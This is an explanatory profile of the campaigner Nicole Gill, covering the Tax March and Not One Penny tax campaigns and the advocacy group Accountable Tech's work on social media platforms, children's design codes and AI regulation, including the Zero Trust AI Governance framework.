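# Nicole Gill: from progressive campaigns to Accountable Tech

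## What campaigns did Nicole Gill run before Accountable Tech?

Nicole Gill is an American campaign organizer who led the Tax March, a progressive group that fought the Republican tax law of 2017. In May 2020, Gill co-founded Accountable Tech, an advocacy group that pressed for tighter rules on social media companies and later on AI companies. Gill was its executive director, and news of its closure came in August 2025. The tax fight is the best-documented example of Gill's political organizing before the move to technology policy.

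Gill ran issue campaigns, which try to win or stop a particular policy rather than elect a candidate. Organizers pick an upcoming decision, such as a vote in Congress, and work out which members might still be persuaded. Then they pressure those members with advertising in their districts, rallies outside their offices and calls from constituents. The usual threat is that voters will remember the decision at the next election.

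Such campaigns often have to start before anyone could set up a nonprofit. Fiscal sponsorship avoids this delay by letting a project use an established nonprofit's legal status. The nonprofit also handles the project's money, usually for a fee. In one common form, the project is not a separate legal entity, and the sponsor combines the project's income and spending with its own on its tax return. This is convenient for the organizers but makes it harder to find out later who paid for what, or when a particular director started work.

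### The early record

Gill reports having campaigned on marriage equality and health care before taxes. The source is a short contributor biography, Tech Policy Press' *Nicole Gill*, which lists national campaigns that Gill led on marriage equality, progressive tax reform and protecting the Affordable Care Act, President Barack Obama's 2010 health insurance law. It also mentions coalitions that won in Congress, in state houses, at the Supreme Court and at the ballot box, but gives no employers or dates. InfluenceWatch's *Nicole Gill* has a similar list but cites only Accountable Tech's own staff page, so it adds no independent support.

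The claims are plausible. In June 2015 the Supreme Court established a nationwide right to same-sex marriage and rejected a major challenge to the Affordable Care Act, so either cause could account for the court victory. But campaigns like these involve dozens of organizations, and the biography alone doesn't show whether Gill "led" a whole national effort or one group's share of it.

Gill's only recorded job title outside the Tax March in this period is campaign director at The Hub Project, a progressive group that designs and runs issue campaigns. The title comes from InfluenceWatch, a directory of advocacy groups that the conservative Capital Research Center publishes and that is critical of progressive groups. Its entry relies on the Tax March's "About" page as of May 20, 2020, for Gill's jobs, so the information probably came from Gill or colleagues. Dates and duties are missing here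 too, and it is unclear whether Gill held the post before the Tax March or alongside it.

The Tax March and The Hub Project had close ties. InfluenceWatch lists both as projects of the Sixteen Thirty Fund, and Michael Linden, The Hub Project's policy and research director, sat on the Tax March's advisory board.

The Sixteen Thirty Fund is a Washington nonprofit that sponsors many progressive projects. Its legal status allows it to lobby and spend some of its money on elections without naming its donors. In 2018 it received $51.7 million from a single donor, whom it did not name. The claim that it sponsored the Tax March seems well founded, even though it comes from a critic, because InfluenceWatch bases it on the wording of the Tax March's own privacy policy. How much money came with the sponsorship is unknown. The only grant to the march for which InfluenceWatch gives an amount is $10,000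 in 2017 from the Avaaz Foundation, the organization behind the online campaigning network Avaaz.

### A law professor's tweet

The idea for the Tax March came from Jennifer Taub, a professor at Vermont Law School, not from Gill. Taub proposed it in a tweet the day after the Women's March of January 2017, according to Regan (2017) in *Tax March protests call for the release of Trump’s returns*. Every president for nearly 40 years had published tax returns. Donald Trump had promised to do so and then declined, citing an Internal Revenue Service audit, although tax experts told Regan that no law stopped a president from releasing returns during an audit. According to InfluenceWatch, Taub was responding to the White House adviser Kellyanne Conway, who had said on television that the public did not care. The comedian Frank Lesser tweeted the same idea, celebrities shared it, and Taub and other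 activists formed a national committee.

The marches were meant to press Trump into releasing his tax returns. If he still refused, Taub hoped they would at least send a message to Congress, which already had the legal power to obtain the returns, according to Brown (2017), in *Western Mass Lawyer Organizes National Tax March*. Taub also pointed to state lawmakers, who were starting to consider requiring presidential candidates to publish theirs.

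The marches took place on April 15, 2017, the traditional tax deadline. Brown counted about 150 of them planned alongside the main one in Washington. Attendance is harder to pin down:

- For the whole country, Democracy Now!'s *Trump Rejects Calls for Transparency* has more than 100,000 people, and other tallies run to about 120,000.
- For New York, Regan reported upwards of 5,000.
- For Washington, Regan wrote only of "thousands", while the tax blog post Don't Mess With Taxes' *Trump Tax March is over, but legislative efforts continue* (2017) has about 25,000. That figure captions a photograph from the march's own Twitter account, and the organizers had expected 10,000 at most, so it deserves some caution.

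A national total above 100,000 seems reasonable. Trump responded on Twitter that "someone should look into who paid for the small organized rallies yesterday."

Neither Regan nor Brown mentions Gill. The people who spoke for the march that spring included Taub and two members of its executive committee: Delvone Michael of the Working Families Party and Ezra Levin of Indivisible, a network of local anti-Trump groups. The earliest dated document that lists Gill as executive director is Not One Penny's press release of December 11, 2017, *At 700 Events Across the Country, Constituents Continue Rallying* (2017). Gill could have taken the job at any point in the eight months between the April marches and that release, or could have been working behind the scenes from the start. So there isn't enough evidence to credit Gill with the marches or the change of direction that followed them.

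### From the returns to the tax bill

That change was smaller than it looks, because the organizers had tied Trump's tax returns to his promised overhaul of the tax code from the beginning. In remarks included in Common Dreams' *Push for Trump's Taxes Gains Steam* (2017), Levin argued that nobody could tell what Trump stood to gain from a new law without knowing what he owned. The article also includes a warning from Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, that secrecy would make tax reform much harder to pass. Americans for Tax Fairness, a partner group, went further in its *Tax March Congressional Recess Toolkit* (2017), which treated opposition to "Trump's $6 trillion tax giveaway" as a reason in itself to march.

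The demand for the returns had stalled after April. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, and the White House refused to release them. Congress would vote on the tax overhaul, however, which gave the campaign a specific decision to try to influence. In an undated appeal for local leaders, the Tax March described itself as "a movement of people organizing around progressive tax policy" and said millionaires and billionaires should get not one penny in tax cuts.

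That line became the name of a coalition, Not One Penny, which launched in August 2017, just after the Senate had failed to pass a health care bill, according to *Liberal groups launch campaign to oppose tax cuts for the wealthy*, a news clip kept by the coalition. Its members had spent months defending the Affordable Care Act and now had organizers to spare. They included the Tax March, Indivisible, MoveOn, Working Families and Stand Up America, as Iowa Starting Line reported in *Not One Penny Campaign Targets Young, Blum*, and their full pledge was "Not one penny in tax cuts for millionaires, billionaires and wealthy corporations." By December the coalition had almost 50 organizations, according to *Reimagining the Tax Code, Getting There with Grassroots Activism* (2017), an article on Rep. Ro Khanna's website.

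The demand's simplicity was useful because people found tax policy dull and hard to follow. In a survey of activists described in the same article, almost 60 percent had recently gone to a rally or protest on a public issue, but only 5 percent had gone to one about tax policy. Nobody needed to understand the tax code to support the pledge, which was circulating before the Republicans had published a bill.

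The coalition opened with rallies in mid-August and a seven-figure advertising campaign against eight House Republicans. Their districts had many white voters without college degrees who had backed Trump but had never shown much passion for tax cuts, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Mooney (2018), *Groups Linked to George Soros Behind Campaign to Repeal Trump Tax Cuts*. When Representative Tim Ryan of Ohio endorsed corporate tax cuts, the coalition spent five figures on a week of advertisements in his district, its first against a Democrat, according to Axios' *Progressive group launches first ad campaign against Dem*.

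Mooney, writing for the conservative Daily Signal, was concerned with money and found that several of the coalition's partner groups had ties to the financier George Soros. Those ties are relevant to who the coalition's allies were, but a grant to a partner group isn't evidence that Soros paid for this campaign.

In the autumn, Republicans amended the bill to repeal the Affordable Care Act's penalty for going without health insurance, a central part of the law. Levin, in KRWG's *As House Passes Disastrous Tax Bill, Progressive Groups Mobilize Grassroots Activity* (2017), said this had made local groups "even more energized", and the coalition announced more than 40 further events. By December 11, it claimed nearly 700 events over two months. In the accompanying press release, it put total participation in the "thousands", so many of the events must have been small. In the same release, Gill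 accused Republicans of pressing on with a bill that their constituents opposed.

Congress passed the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act anyway, and Trump signed it on December 22, 2017. It permanently cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent and cut most individual rates through 2025.

The campaign then switched from trying to block the law to seeking its repeal. The Tax March began a cross-country tour in Kansas, which had reversed its own tax cuts after budget shortfalls, according to one of the Not One Penny press clips. Over 100 days, the tour held events in more than 40 cities in 20 states. Senator Bernie Sanders spoke at several, including one in Green Bay, Wisconsin, that drew an estimated 1,000 people, according to a local report in Not One Penny's *News & Updates*.

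The tour ended around Tax Day with more than 100 events over one April weekend. Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader in the House, agreed to headline the anniversary events, and the announcement, Not One Penny's *House Democratic Leader Nancy Pelosi Will Headline Event* (2018), included statements from her and Gill. On April 17 Pelosi and Schumer held a rally on Capitol Hill, for which Gill issued the coalition's statement (Not One Penny, 2018). These documents show that party leaders publicly supported the campaign, but not whether Gill influenced what they did in Congress.

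In the March announcement, Gill said the law raised taxes on 92 million middle-class families, and Pelosi said 83 percent of the cuts went to the richest one percent. Both figures come from the Tax Policy Center, a nonpartisan research group, and describe 2027, after the cuts for individuals would have expired. The center expected most households to pay less in 2018, so a listener who took Gill's statement at face value and then looked at a pay slip could reasonably have felt misled.

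### Did the law stay unpopular?

By early 2018, several large employers had announced one-time bonuses and credited the new law, and some Democrats were nervous about attacking it. "There's only so long you can push a one-time bonus," Gill said that February, in a clip that Not One Penny reproduced. Gill argued that the law was still the same bill that had polled at 35 percent in December, and that Democrats should keep talking about it. In another interview, Gill warned that "if Democrats run from this fight, they will end up regretting it."

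Gill was right that the tax bill was unpopular in December. Around the time it passed, 55 percent of Americans opposed it and about one in three supported it, according to The Nation's *How to Make Lawmakers Rue the Day They Voted for This Scam*. But opinion was already moving in the law's favor during those interviews. *Americans Warm to Trump's Tax Cuts* (Perisic, 2018) reports two polls that found growing support. In Monmouth University's poll, support rose from 26 percent in December to 44 percent in late January. In a New York Times/SurveyMonkey poll, it rose from 37 percent at the signing to 51 percent in February, with 46 percent opposed. Pew Research Center's *Public Has Mixed Expectations for New Tax Law* (2018) also found the public divided in January, a much better result for the law than the December numbers.

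The point about bonuses held up better. Later in 2018, the Office of Speaker Emerita Pelosi collected press reports that the cuts were winning Republicans little support. In one survey, about a quarter of Americans had noticed a bigger paycheck because of the law, and only 4 percent called the increase substantial. In another, more voters expected the law to hurt them than to help them. Pelosi's staff had good reason to choose the most negative coverage, so these reports are weak evidence of a general decline in support, but they do suggest that the winter rise did not lead to lasting enthusiasm.

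In the November 2018 elections, Democrats gained about 40 seats and won the House, while Republicans slightly enlarged their Senate majority. This result is consistent with Gill's advice but is weak evidence for it, because the president's party nearly always loses House seats at a midterm and Democratic candidates talked more about health care than about taxes. The two subjects overlapped, since the tax law had ended the penalty for going without health insurance, but nobody can tell how many votes the tax campaign changed.

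The election did help with the march's original demand. Winning the House gave Democrats control of the Ways and Means Committee, which asked for Trump's tax returns in 2019 under the power Taub had pointed to. After a long court fight, the committee obtained and released six years of returns in late 2022.

The campaign failed to get the law repealed. Democrats held the White House and both chambers of Congress in 2021 and 2022 and left most of the 2017 cuts in place. Much of the law was due to expire at the end of 2025, and by May of that year The Boston Globe was reporting Republican plans to extend it alongside at least $1.5 trillion in spending cuts. Trump signed the extension on July 4, making most of the individual cuts permanent and removing the scheduled tax increases behind Gill's figure of 92 million families. The evidence that the law was unpopular for most of its life is patchy,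 and any unpopularity was not enough to undo it.

### The Pathfinder post

It is also unclear when Gill left the Tax March. Gill was still executive director on April 17, 2018, but Maura Quint, a humor writer, held the post by May 2020. Between those dates, the group ran a bus tour for higher taxes on the rich in the summer of 2019 and announced $1.2 million of advertisements against four Republican senators in March 2020. Gill's role in either campaign is unclear.

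InfluenceWatch, citing the Tax March page from May 2020, lists Gill as senior adviser to the chief executive of Pathfinder International, a nonprofit that works on reproductive health around the world. If so, the chief executive was Lois Quam. Devex reports that Quam stayed for seven years, and its *Structural shake-up at Pathfinder under new CEO* covers her early changes there. No statement from Pathfinder or Gill confirms the appointment, and Gill's Tech Policy Press biography leaves it out. The job may already have ended when InfluenceWatch read the page, since staff lists go out of date and Gill was starting Accountable Tech that month.

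## What did Accountable Tech do about social media platforms?

Gill and Jesse Lehrich announced Accountable Tech on May 27, 2020, the day after Twitter first put fact-check labels on posts by Trump. Lehrich had been the foreign policy spokesman for Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. The two wanted to press technology companies to fight "the proliferation of online misinformation, deception, and manipulation", according to the Los Angeles Times report excerpted in Accountable Tech's *Twitter becomes Trump’s latest enemy after it tags his claims as false* (2020). This kind of work is called platform accountability, which means making social media and search companies answer, through law or public pressure, for harms linked to their products.

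In *Accountable Tech*, a profile on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist, the group explained why it sees misinformation as a by-product of social media platforms' business model. Platforms make their money from advertising that relies on personal data. The longer people stay, the more data a company collects and the more ads it can show, so its engineers design feeds to hold attention. Outrageous posts hold attention well whether or not they are true. Deleting bad posts one at a time therefore won't solve the problem, in the group's view.

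Academics working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, later tested part of this. For three months around the 2020 election, they showed some Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first. Those users spent less time on the platforms, as the diagnosis predicts, but their political attitudes barely changed and they saw more material from untrustworthy sources. Lehrich told Politico it was "a little bit absurd" to draw conclusions from changing one feature for three months, according to *Newsroom*, Accountable Tech's archive of statements and press coverage. He is right that the study doesn't show ranking is harmless, since everybody else's feed stayed the same, but the results still count against the simplest version of the diagnosis.

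Gill ran the organization and its strategy, according to a biography on the website of Mental Health America, a nonprofit. Lehrich had spent a decade in political communications, as Tech Policy Press' *Jesse Lehrich* notes. He gave most of the group's press quotes in 2020 and 2021, but Gill was quoted more often from 2022, and by 2024 she was the only founder speaking for the group. It is unclear when Lehrich left. The Messenger, a news site, called him "co-founder and senior advisor" in May 2023, which suggests he had a smaller role by then, and the last quotes from him in Accountable Tech's archive are from the end of December 2023.

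### Facebook's Oversight Board

In its first campaign, in June 2020, Accountable Tech spent a five-figure sum on Facebook ads aimed at Facebook's employees, some of whom had just walked out over the company's handling of Trump's posts. Its second campaign targeted the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Facebook was setting up to rule on disputed content decisions. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had suggested a "supreme court" in April 2018. Two years later the board had 20 members but had not yet heard a case.

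Accountable Tech objected to the board's limits as well as its delays. At first, the board could review only posts that Facebook had already removed, so a user could not ask it to take down a false claim about voting. It had no authority over the ranking algorithms, and Facebook did not have to follow its policy advice. "The Oversight Board isn't designed to fix Facebook's toxic policies," Gill said in the launch statement (Accountable Tech, 2020), "but to lend an air of legitimacy to them." She called many of the members "people of integrity" who had been "sold a bill of goods".

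The group's ads were harsher. Solon (2020) reports in *Months before it starts, Facebook's oversight board is already under fire* that it spent $25,000 on Facebook and LinkedIn to reach the five US board members it had singled out and their networks. Most of the ads told a member to speak up or step down. The one about Michael McConnell, a conservative law professor at Stanford, demanded his removal because he had read a racial slur aloud in class. White (2020) pointed out in *Former Clinton Aide Kickstarts Ad Crusade Against Facebook’s Oversight Board* that McConnell had been quoting a historical source and had condemned the words. The ad ended "Michael McConnell has to go," which is hard to reconcile with Lehrich's statement to Solon that the goal was not to make personal attacks.

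On July 20 the group turned the demand into an open letter to the same five people, reproduced in Accountable Tech's *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter Urging Facebook Oversight Board Members* (2020). Ten organizations signed it, including the Sierra Club, NARAL Pro-Choice America and Indivisible, an ally from Gill's tax campaign. They had new evidence from Facebook's own civil rights auditors, who had concluded that the board's narrow remit made it "impossible" to review election content meaningfully. ProPublica had also found that nearly half of the top-performing Facebook posts about voting by mail since April were false or misleading. The signers asked the members to demand real authority at once or leave publicly.

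None of the five resigned in protest, though one, Pamela Karlan, left in early 2021 for a job at the Justice Department. In August, three Democratic leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee told board members that they should press Facebook to change, and resign if it refused, according to the committee Democrats' *EC Leaders Concerned by Facebook Oversight Board's Limited Authority*. That was close to the campaign's demand, though nothing shows that the lawmakers took it from the campaign. Accountable Tech repeated the demand in September in its *Statement on Facebook Oversight Board’s Press Offensive*.

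*Facebook's fight against outside oversight* (Abril, 2020) reported that the board began accepting appeals in late October. It issued its first decisions in January 2021, after the election, and that spring it also began taking appeals about posts that Facebook had left up. The campaign deserves little credit for this last change, because a board spokeswoman had promised it on the day the ads launched.

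### The 2020 election and the charge of partisanship

In September the group published an "Election Integrity Roadmap" for social media companies and announced $250,000 of advertising to promote it. The main proposals appear in Accountable Tech (2020) and, with some further detail, in a critical article by The Washington Times (2020):

- Accounts that repeatedly spread election falsehoods would collect strikes, and each strike would further limit how many people saw their posts.
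- "Platform Poll Watchers", drawn from state election officials and expert nonprofits, would promote reliable information and answer false claims as they spread.
- Facebook and Twitter would switch off algorithmic curation from October 20 until the election.
- As polls closed, moderators would check election posts from the largest accounts before publication.

The last idea, "preclearance", was the most intrusive, and the group narrowed it in October. The revised version, in Accountable Tech (2020), covered federal candidates and accounts with more than 100,000 followers, and only if they had already broken election rules. A moderator would review each of their posts about voting, and most would appear within ten minutes. False posts would carry a warning that readers had to click through, and the platform would block incitement and voter intimidation. The group compared this to the short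 delay on live television and to the Voting Rights Act, which required states with a history of discrimination to get approval for new voting laws. The second comparison is weak because that law restrained governments, while preclearance would have restrained speakers, including people running for office.

Neither release quotes Gill, so Gill's part in the proposals is unknown beyond having run the organization that made them.

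No major platform seems to have adopted Poll Watchers or preclearance, but Facebook and Twitter each partly met a related demand. In late September, Accountable Tech and its partners asked Facebook to stop recommending groups to users until the election results were certified, and on October 28 Zuckerberg told senators that the company had stopped recommending political groups. In January 2021, Twitter introduced a strike system for election falsehoods. Lehrich praised it, then learned a year later that Twitter had stopped enforcing it after about two months. Many researchers and civil rights groups were asking for similar changes, so Accountable Tech's influence is impossible to isolate.

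These proposals led critics to call the group a partisan effort to police speech. The Washington Times described it as a former Clinton staffer's attempt to "help dethrone" Trump online, and said that preclearance seemed to undermine the internet's openness. Lehrich had told Axios that on matters of truth, hate or democracy, "being neutral is nothing to be proud of," a remark critics could use. Concern about the approach extended beyond conservatives. Writing about the companies' policies in general, Human Rights Watch said in *Can Social Media Platforms Stop Electoral Disinformation and Respect Free Speech?* (2020) that even well-intentioned moderation of election falsehoods can silence political expression and dissent.

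The group answered that its rules would apply to everyone, and that Facebook and Twitter had already labeled posts by both Democrats and Republicans. In a later framework, *Democracy By Design*, it argued that limiting a repeat offender's reach avoided a "false choice between censorship and inaction". The first answer is true but incomplete, because a neutral rule can still affect mostly one side, and in the autumn of 2020 the best-known source of false claims about voting was President Donald Trump.

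After Facebook suspended Trump's accounts over the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, Accountable Tech campaigned for two years with the liberal watchdog Media Matters to make the ban permanent. In December 2022, Accountable Tech published a count of more than 350 posts on Trump's own network, Truth Social, that it judged would break Facebook's rules. Gill led the public argument against his return, saying there was "absolutely no justification" for it. Meta announced in January 2023 that it would restore the accounts, and did so the next month.

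At other times the group wanted more political speech. In November 2020 Gill attacked Facebook and Google for keeping their bans on political ads during Georgia's Senate runoffs, and in 2024 the group campaigned against Instagram's decision to stop recommending political posts by default. For that campaign it tracked five large accounts and found that their average reach fell by 65 percent. All five were Democratic or progressive, because the conservative accounts the group invited did not agree to take part. So "partisan" fairly describes the founders' backgrounds and whose interests they usually had in mind. "Policing speech" describes preclearance and the campaign against Trump's accounts much better than it does the rest of the group's work, which was increasingly about data and product design.

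### Surveillance advertising

Accountable Tech's campaign against targeted ads followed from its diagnosis of the problem. If advertising based on personal data rewards companies for holding attention regardless of the harm, a ban would remove that reward without anyone having to judge individual posts. In March 2021, 38 groups, including Accountable Tech, called for a ban on what they named "surveillance advertising". Lehrich told WIRED he was "frankly shocked by how much appetite there was for this". In a poll Accountable Tech had commissioned, 81 percent of respondents favored stopping companies from collecting personal data to target ads, and 63 percent favored breaking up companies such as Facebook and Google.

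The poll question, at least as WIRED quoted it, didn't mention what users get in return. Standage (2015) observed in *Is the surveillance-based ad model setting itself up for a fall?* that most people seemed happy to accept targeted ads in exchange for free services. Accountable Tech also used the technique it wanted to ban when, in June 2021, it joined Media Matters in aiming ads at people who listed Facebook as their employer. This fits Accountable Tech's own definition of surveillance advertising as targeting based on personal data.

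In September 2021 the group petitioned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law, to ban the practice as an "unfair method of competition". The group argued that companies like Facebook, Google and Amazon could use data from one line of business to strengthen another, and that smaller rivals could not keep up. This route was attractive because it did not need a vote in Congress. The FTC invited comments and received dozens of submissions, along with more than 2,000 from grassroots supporters.

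In January 2022, Representatives Anna Eshoo and Jan Schakowsky and Senator Cory Booker introduced the Banning Surveillance Advertising Act in Congress. The bill would have stopped ad companies from using personal data to target ads, but allowed ads based on a user's broad location or the content of a page. Its sponsors reintroduced it in September 2023, but it never passed. The FTC opened an inquiry into "commercial surveillance" in August 2022, under a different legal power from the one cited in the petition. The agency had not issued a rule by the time its chair, Lina Khan, left in January 2025.

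In *A message from Accountable Tech*, the group's closing message, Gill listed among its achievements "defining surveillance advertising, a phrase now used industry-wide". If "defining" means coining, the claim is wrong, or at best badly overstated. Standage's headline used nearly the same words five years before the group existed. Digiday reported that the term "surveillance capitalism", which the Harvard professor Shoshana Zuboff made famous in a 2019 book, had already laid the groundwork for the phrase. Matthew Crain published *Profit over Privacy*, a scholarly history of surveillance advertising, in the same year as the petition, and must have begun it long before.

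Accountable Tech probably helped to spread the term "surveillance advertising" in Washington. Khan also favored it, and AdExchanger's trade podcast *The Big Story* credits it jointly to academics, privacy advocates and people on Capitol Hill. After the petition, an industry lawyer asked in AdExchanger's *Surveillance Advertising* how advertisers had let the label "gain a foothold" with lawmakers and regulators.

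### Musk and Twitter's advertisers

Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter in April 2022 and promised looser moderation. Accountable Tech led a coalition called Stop the Deal, which lobbied regulators and Tesla shareholders but failed to prevent the sale. After Musk took over in late October, the group turned to Twitter's advertisers. They supplied most of the company's revenue, so a few large brands had more power over it than millions of users did.

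On November 1, more than 40 organizations wrote to Twitter's top 20 advertisers, asking them to tell Musk that they would suspend all advertising if he undermined the site's moderation. Musk had just assured brands that Twitter would not become a "free-for-all hellscape". Three days after the letter, he laid off about half the staff, and the coalition, by now more than 60 groups, called for an immediate halt to advertising. Gill, one of the coalition's main speakers, told reporters that Twitter was "not safe for users or for advertisers" unless Musk could enforce the rules it already had.

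Musk responded the same day, blaming "activist groups" for a "massive drop in revenue" and accusing them of trying to destroy free speech in America. Ad spending on Twitter was indeed down by more than 70 percent in December, according to Reuters figures that Digiday cited. But Musk overstated the activists' role. General Motors had paused its ads before the letter went out, and the layoffs and a wave of fake "verified" accounts that November would have alarmed many brands anyway. The pressure also failed in its aim, as Musk restored Trump's account within three weeks of the letter and kept cutting moderation.

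### Google's records of visits to abortion clinics

In June 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and phone location records became possible evidence in prosecutions. The next month, Google promised to delete visits to abortion clinics and other sensitive places from users' Location History, an optional log of where a phone has been.

Accountable Tech tested Google's pledge. Aditi Ramesh, its policy manager, and colleagues traveled to clinics with phones that had the setting switched on, then checked whether the visit stayed in the account. An NBC News crew filmed one test. In the first round, which began about five months after the pledge, Google kept the record in about 60 percent of cases. In the second, in November 2023, the group ran eight experiments across seven states, and Google kept the record in about 50 percent of cases.

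With only eight trips, each one moves the rate by 12.5 points, so the apparent improvement from 60 to 50 percent could easily be chance, and neither figure is a reliable estimate for the country. The tests were still enough to check the promise, because even a handful of retained visits meant that deletion was not working dependably. A Washington Post columnist independently found the same failure in May 2023, and Democratic senators demanded an explanation from Google that month. Marlo McGriff, the director of product for Google Maps, disputed the group's findings.

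In December 2023 Google announced that it would, by default, store Location History on users' own phones instead of its servers and delete it after three months. This went further than the original pledge, since Google can't hand over records that it doesn't hold. "We are encouraged by their latest announcement", Gill said in Accountable Tech's *Google is rolling out new protections for our location data* (2023). A month later the group published its second round of test results and said in the headline that Google was "still failing", although it had run the tests before the announcement. The campaign may well have contributed to the change, but Google had another strong motive, because the new design would let it stop answering the many police warrants it received for the data of everyone near a crime scene.

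### Design codes for children

Accountable Tech won most often in state legislatures, where it supported age-appropriate design codes. These laws require online services likely to be used by minors to build in privacy and safety protections. Britain had the first, and in December 2021 Accountable Tech helped launch a coalition to bring the idea to the United States. California passed its version in 2022, requiring companies to give children high privacy settings by default, estimate users' ages, and assess each product for risks to children. Gill called it "a transformative model for other states and countries". According to Bloomberg Law, 5Rights, a children's charity that had promoted the British code, did more to shape the California law than Accountable Tech did.

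NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued on free-speech grounds. It argued that the state makes a company its censor by requiring it to identify content that might harm children and plan how to limit it. Age estimation may also require adults to identify themselves to read lawful material. Supporters replied that the codes regulate how companies use data and design products, including features such as autoplay, rather than content. Gill made a similar distinction in May 2023, when she opposed state bills that would have kept young people off social media altogether and called for safer design instead.

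The courts have accepted parts of both arguments:

- **California.** A federal judge blocked the law in September 2023. In August 2024 an appeals court agreed that the risk assessments probably violated the First Amendment, but told the judge to reconsider the rest. The judge blocked the law again in March 2025, and the state appealed.
- **Maryland.** The legislature passed its code unanimously, and it took effect in October 2024. NetChoice sued the following February. Gill called the suit an attempt "to achieve what they couldn't in Annapolis", the state capital. By mid-2025 no court had blocked the law.
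- **Vermont.** Governor Phil Scott vetoed a privacy bill containing a code in June 2024, then signed a separate one in June 2025, with a start date of January 1, 2027.

The California and Maryland cases were undecided in mid-2025, and later rulings may have changed either law's status. Vermont's code did not yet apply to any company when Accountable Tech closed.

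## How did Accountable Tech come to work on AI policy, and what did Gill argue for?

Accountable Tech turned to AI in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI's ChatGPT had drawn political attention to the technology. On May 16, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that Congress should create an AI agency and require companies to get licenses. The same day, Fast Company published Gill's op-ed "Is OpenAI CEO Sam Altman the new Mark Zuckerberg?" The summary line in Accountable Tech's *POV* (2023) contrasts the scrutiny Gill wanted with the "bipartisan steak dinner" that Congress was giving Altman.

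Accountable Tech's *ChatGPT Could Leave Europe, OpenAI CEO Warns* (2023) quotes Gill's complaint that lawmakers "appear poised to trust Altman to self-regulate". The charge is odd because Altman had just asked for a license, but Gill's experience with social media helps to explain it. She told Politico that month that social media companies made small safety changes for children while lobbying legislatures "to do absolutely nothing to regulate them". Altman soon gave her suspicion some support by warning that OpenAI might leave Europe over the European Union's planned AI law, although he backed down within days.

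At first, the group's main concern about AI was what it might do to social media and elections. Lambe (2023), a member of its policy staff, named damage to the "information ecosystem" and to elections as the most pressing risks of generative AI. In a July 2023 comment to the White House science office, Accountable Tech (2023) introduced itself as an advocate for repairing that ecosystem. Gill told NPR in January 2024 that AI was "mostly just turbocharging existing efforts" to spread disinformation.

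Accountable Tech extended its distrust of self-regulation to AI. Before Senate hearings on AI in September 2023, it bought ads and published a report on technology companies' broken promises about privacy and safety. Its worry about concentrated power also applied to AI, since Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were developing it with data and computing power that new rivals lacked. The group probably had a practical motive too, because it wanted new laws and so had to work on what lawmakers were discussing. Lehrich said that September that AI was "sucking up all of the oxygen" in Washington.

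Accountable Tech continued its work on platforms throughout, including the campaigns for design codes. In her most widely quoted remark of January 2025, Gill called Meta's decision to end fact-checking in the United States "a gift to Donald Trump and extremists around the world". That May, five young adults working with the group posed as teenagers to test Instagram's new protections for minors. According to Accountable Tech, Instagram showed all five inappropriate content.

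### The Zero Trust framework

On July 21, 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed with the White House on voluntary AI safeguards. In Accountable Tech's *Statement on Big Tech Companies’ Commitment to Voluntary AI Safeguards* (2023), Gill welcomed the safeguards as "important first steps". But she wanted laws requiring companies "to prove the safety of their products before they are deployed".

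Three weeks later, on August 10, that demand became the third principle of Zero Trust AI Governance, a policy framework that Accountable Tech published with the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the AI Now Institute, a research group. They timed it for the day before a mass test of AI models, encouraged by the White House, at the hacker convention DEF CON. The announcement, Accountable Tech (2023), quotes Lehrich but not Gill, and it is unknown how much of the framework she drafted. Her July statement is the best evidence that she believed in the framework's central idea.

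The name comes from computer security, where a zero-trust network checks each request for access, even from users and devices already inside it. The three groups wanted lawmakers to treat AI companies similarly. In CyberScoop's *Tech advocacy groups want a zero-trust framework to protect the public*, Ben Winters of EPIC, one of the framework's authors, said the aim was to reverse the premise that companies could regulate themselves.

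Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) sets out three principles.

**Enforce existing laws first.** The groups wanted agencies to apply discrimination, consumer protection and competition law to AI without waiting for Congress. They pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission had already forced companies to delete algorithms trained on improperly obtained data. They also wanted the government to clarify that Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what their users post, does not cover what a chatbot writes.

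The groups argued for simple prohibitions. They would ban some uses of AI outright, including emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring, facial recognition in public spaces, and fully automated hiring or firing. They would also ban surveillance advertising, which Accountable Tech had already campaigned against, and limit companies' use of sensitive data to what is strictly necessary to provide a requested service. The most drastic proposal would stop dominant cloud computing providers from owning or having a financial interest in large commercial AI products.

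**Put the burden of proof on companies.** A company would have to show that its system is not harmful at any stage, from development to use. The proposal was based on drug approval, in which a manufacturer must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a drug. Only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials succeeds.

### What a chatbot company would have to show

Suppose a company wants to release a general-purpose chatbot, and its own tests show that the chatbot sometimes gives confident but false answers about medicines.

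Under the voluntary commitments, the company would have staff and outsiders try to get harmful output from the system, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The company would also share information about dangers with other companies and report publicly on what the system could and couldn't do. It would then decide for itself whether the errors about medicines were bad enough to delay the release. EPIC noted that the White House had not explained how it would hold anyone to these promises.

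Under the framework, the company would need approval first. It would have to provide:

- a record of the harms it could reasonably foresee, including the false medical answers, and its plans for reducing them
- evidence that the chatbot works as advertised, which would be a demanding test if the company recommended it for health questions
- evidence that it obeys existing law and meets the standards in the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which cover safety, discrimination, privacy, explanations and access to a human alternative.

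A regulator could demand more tests or changes before approving the chatbot, and a public version of the documents would go into a federal database. After release, independent auditors with full access to the system and its data would assess its effects on privacy and civil rights each year. The company would have to tell users they were dealing with AI, take complaints, report serious new risks quickly, and follow standards for labeling AI-generated media.

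If the company were Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the ban on cloud providers owning AI products might block the chatbot even if it were safe. The ban would probably also have forced Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI.

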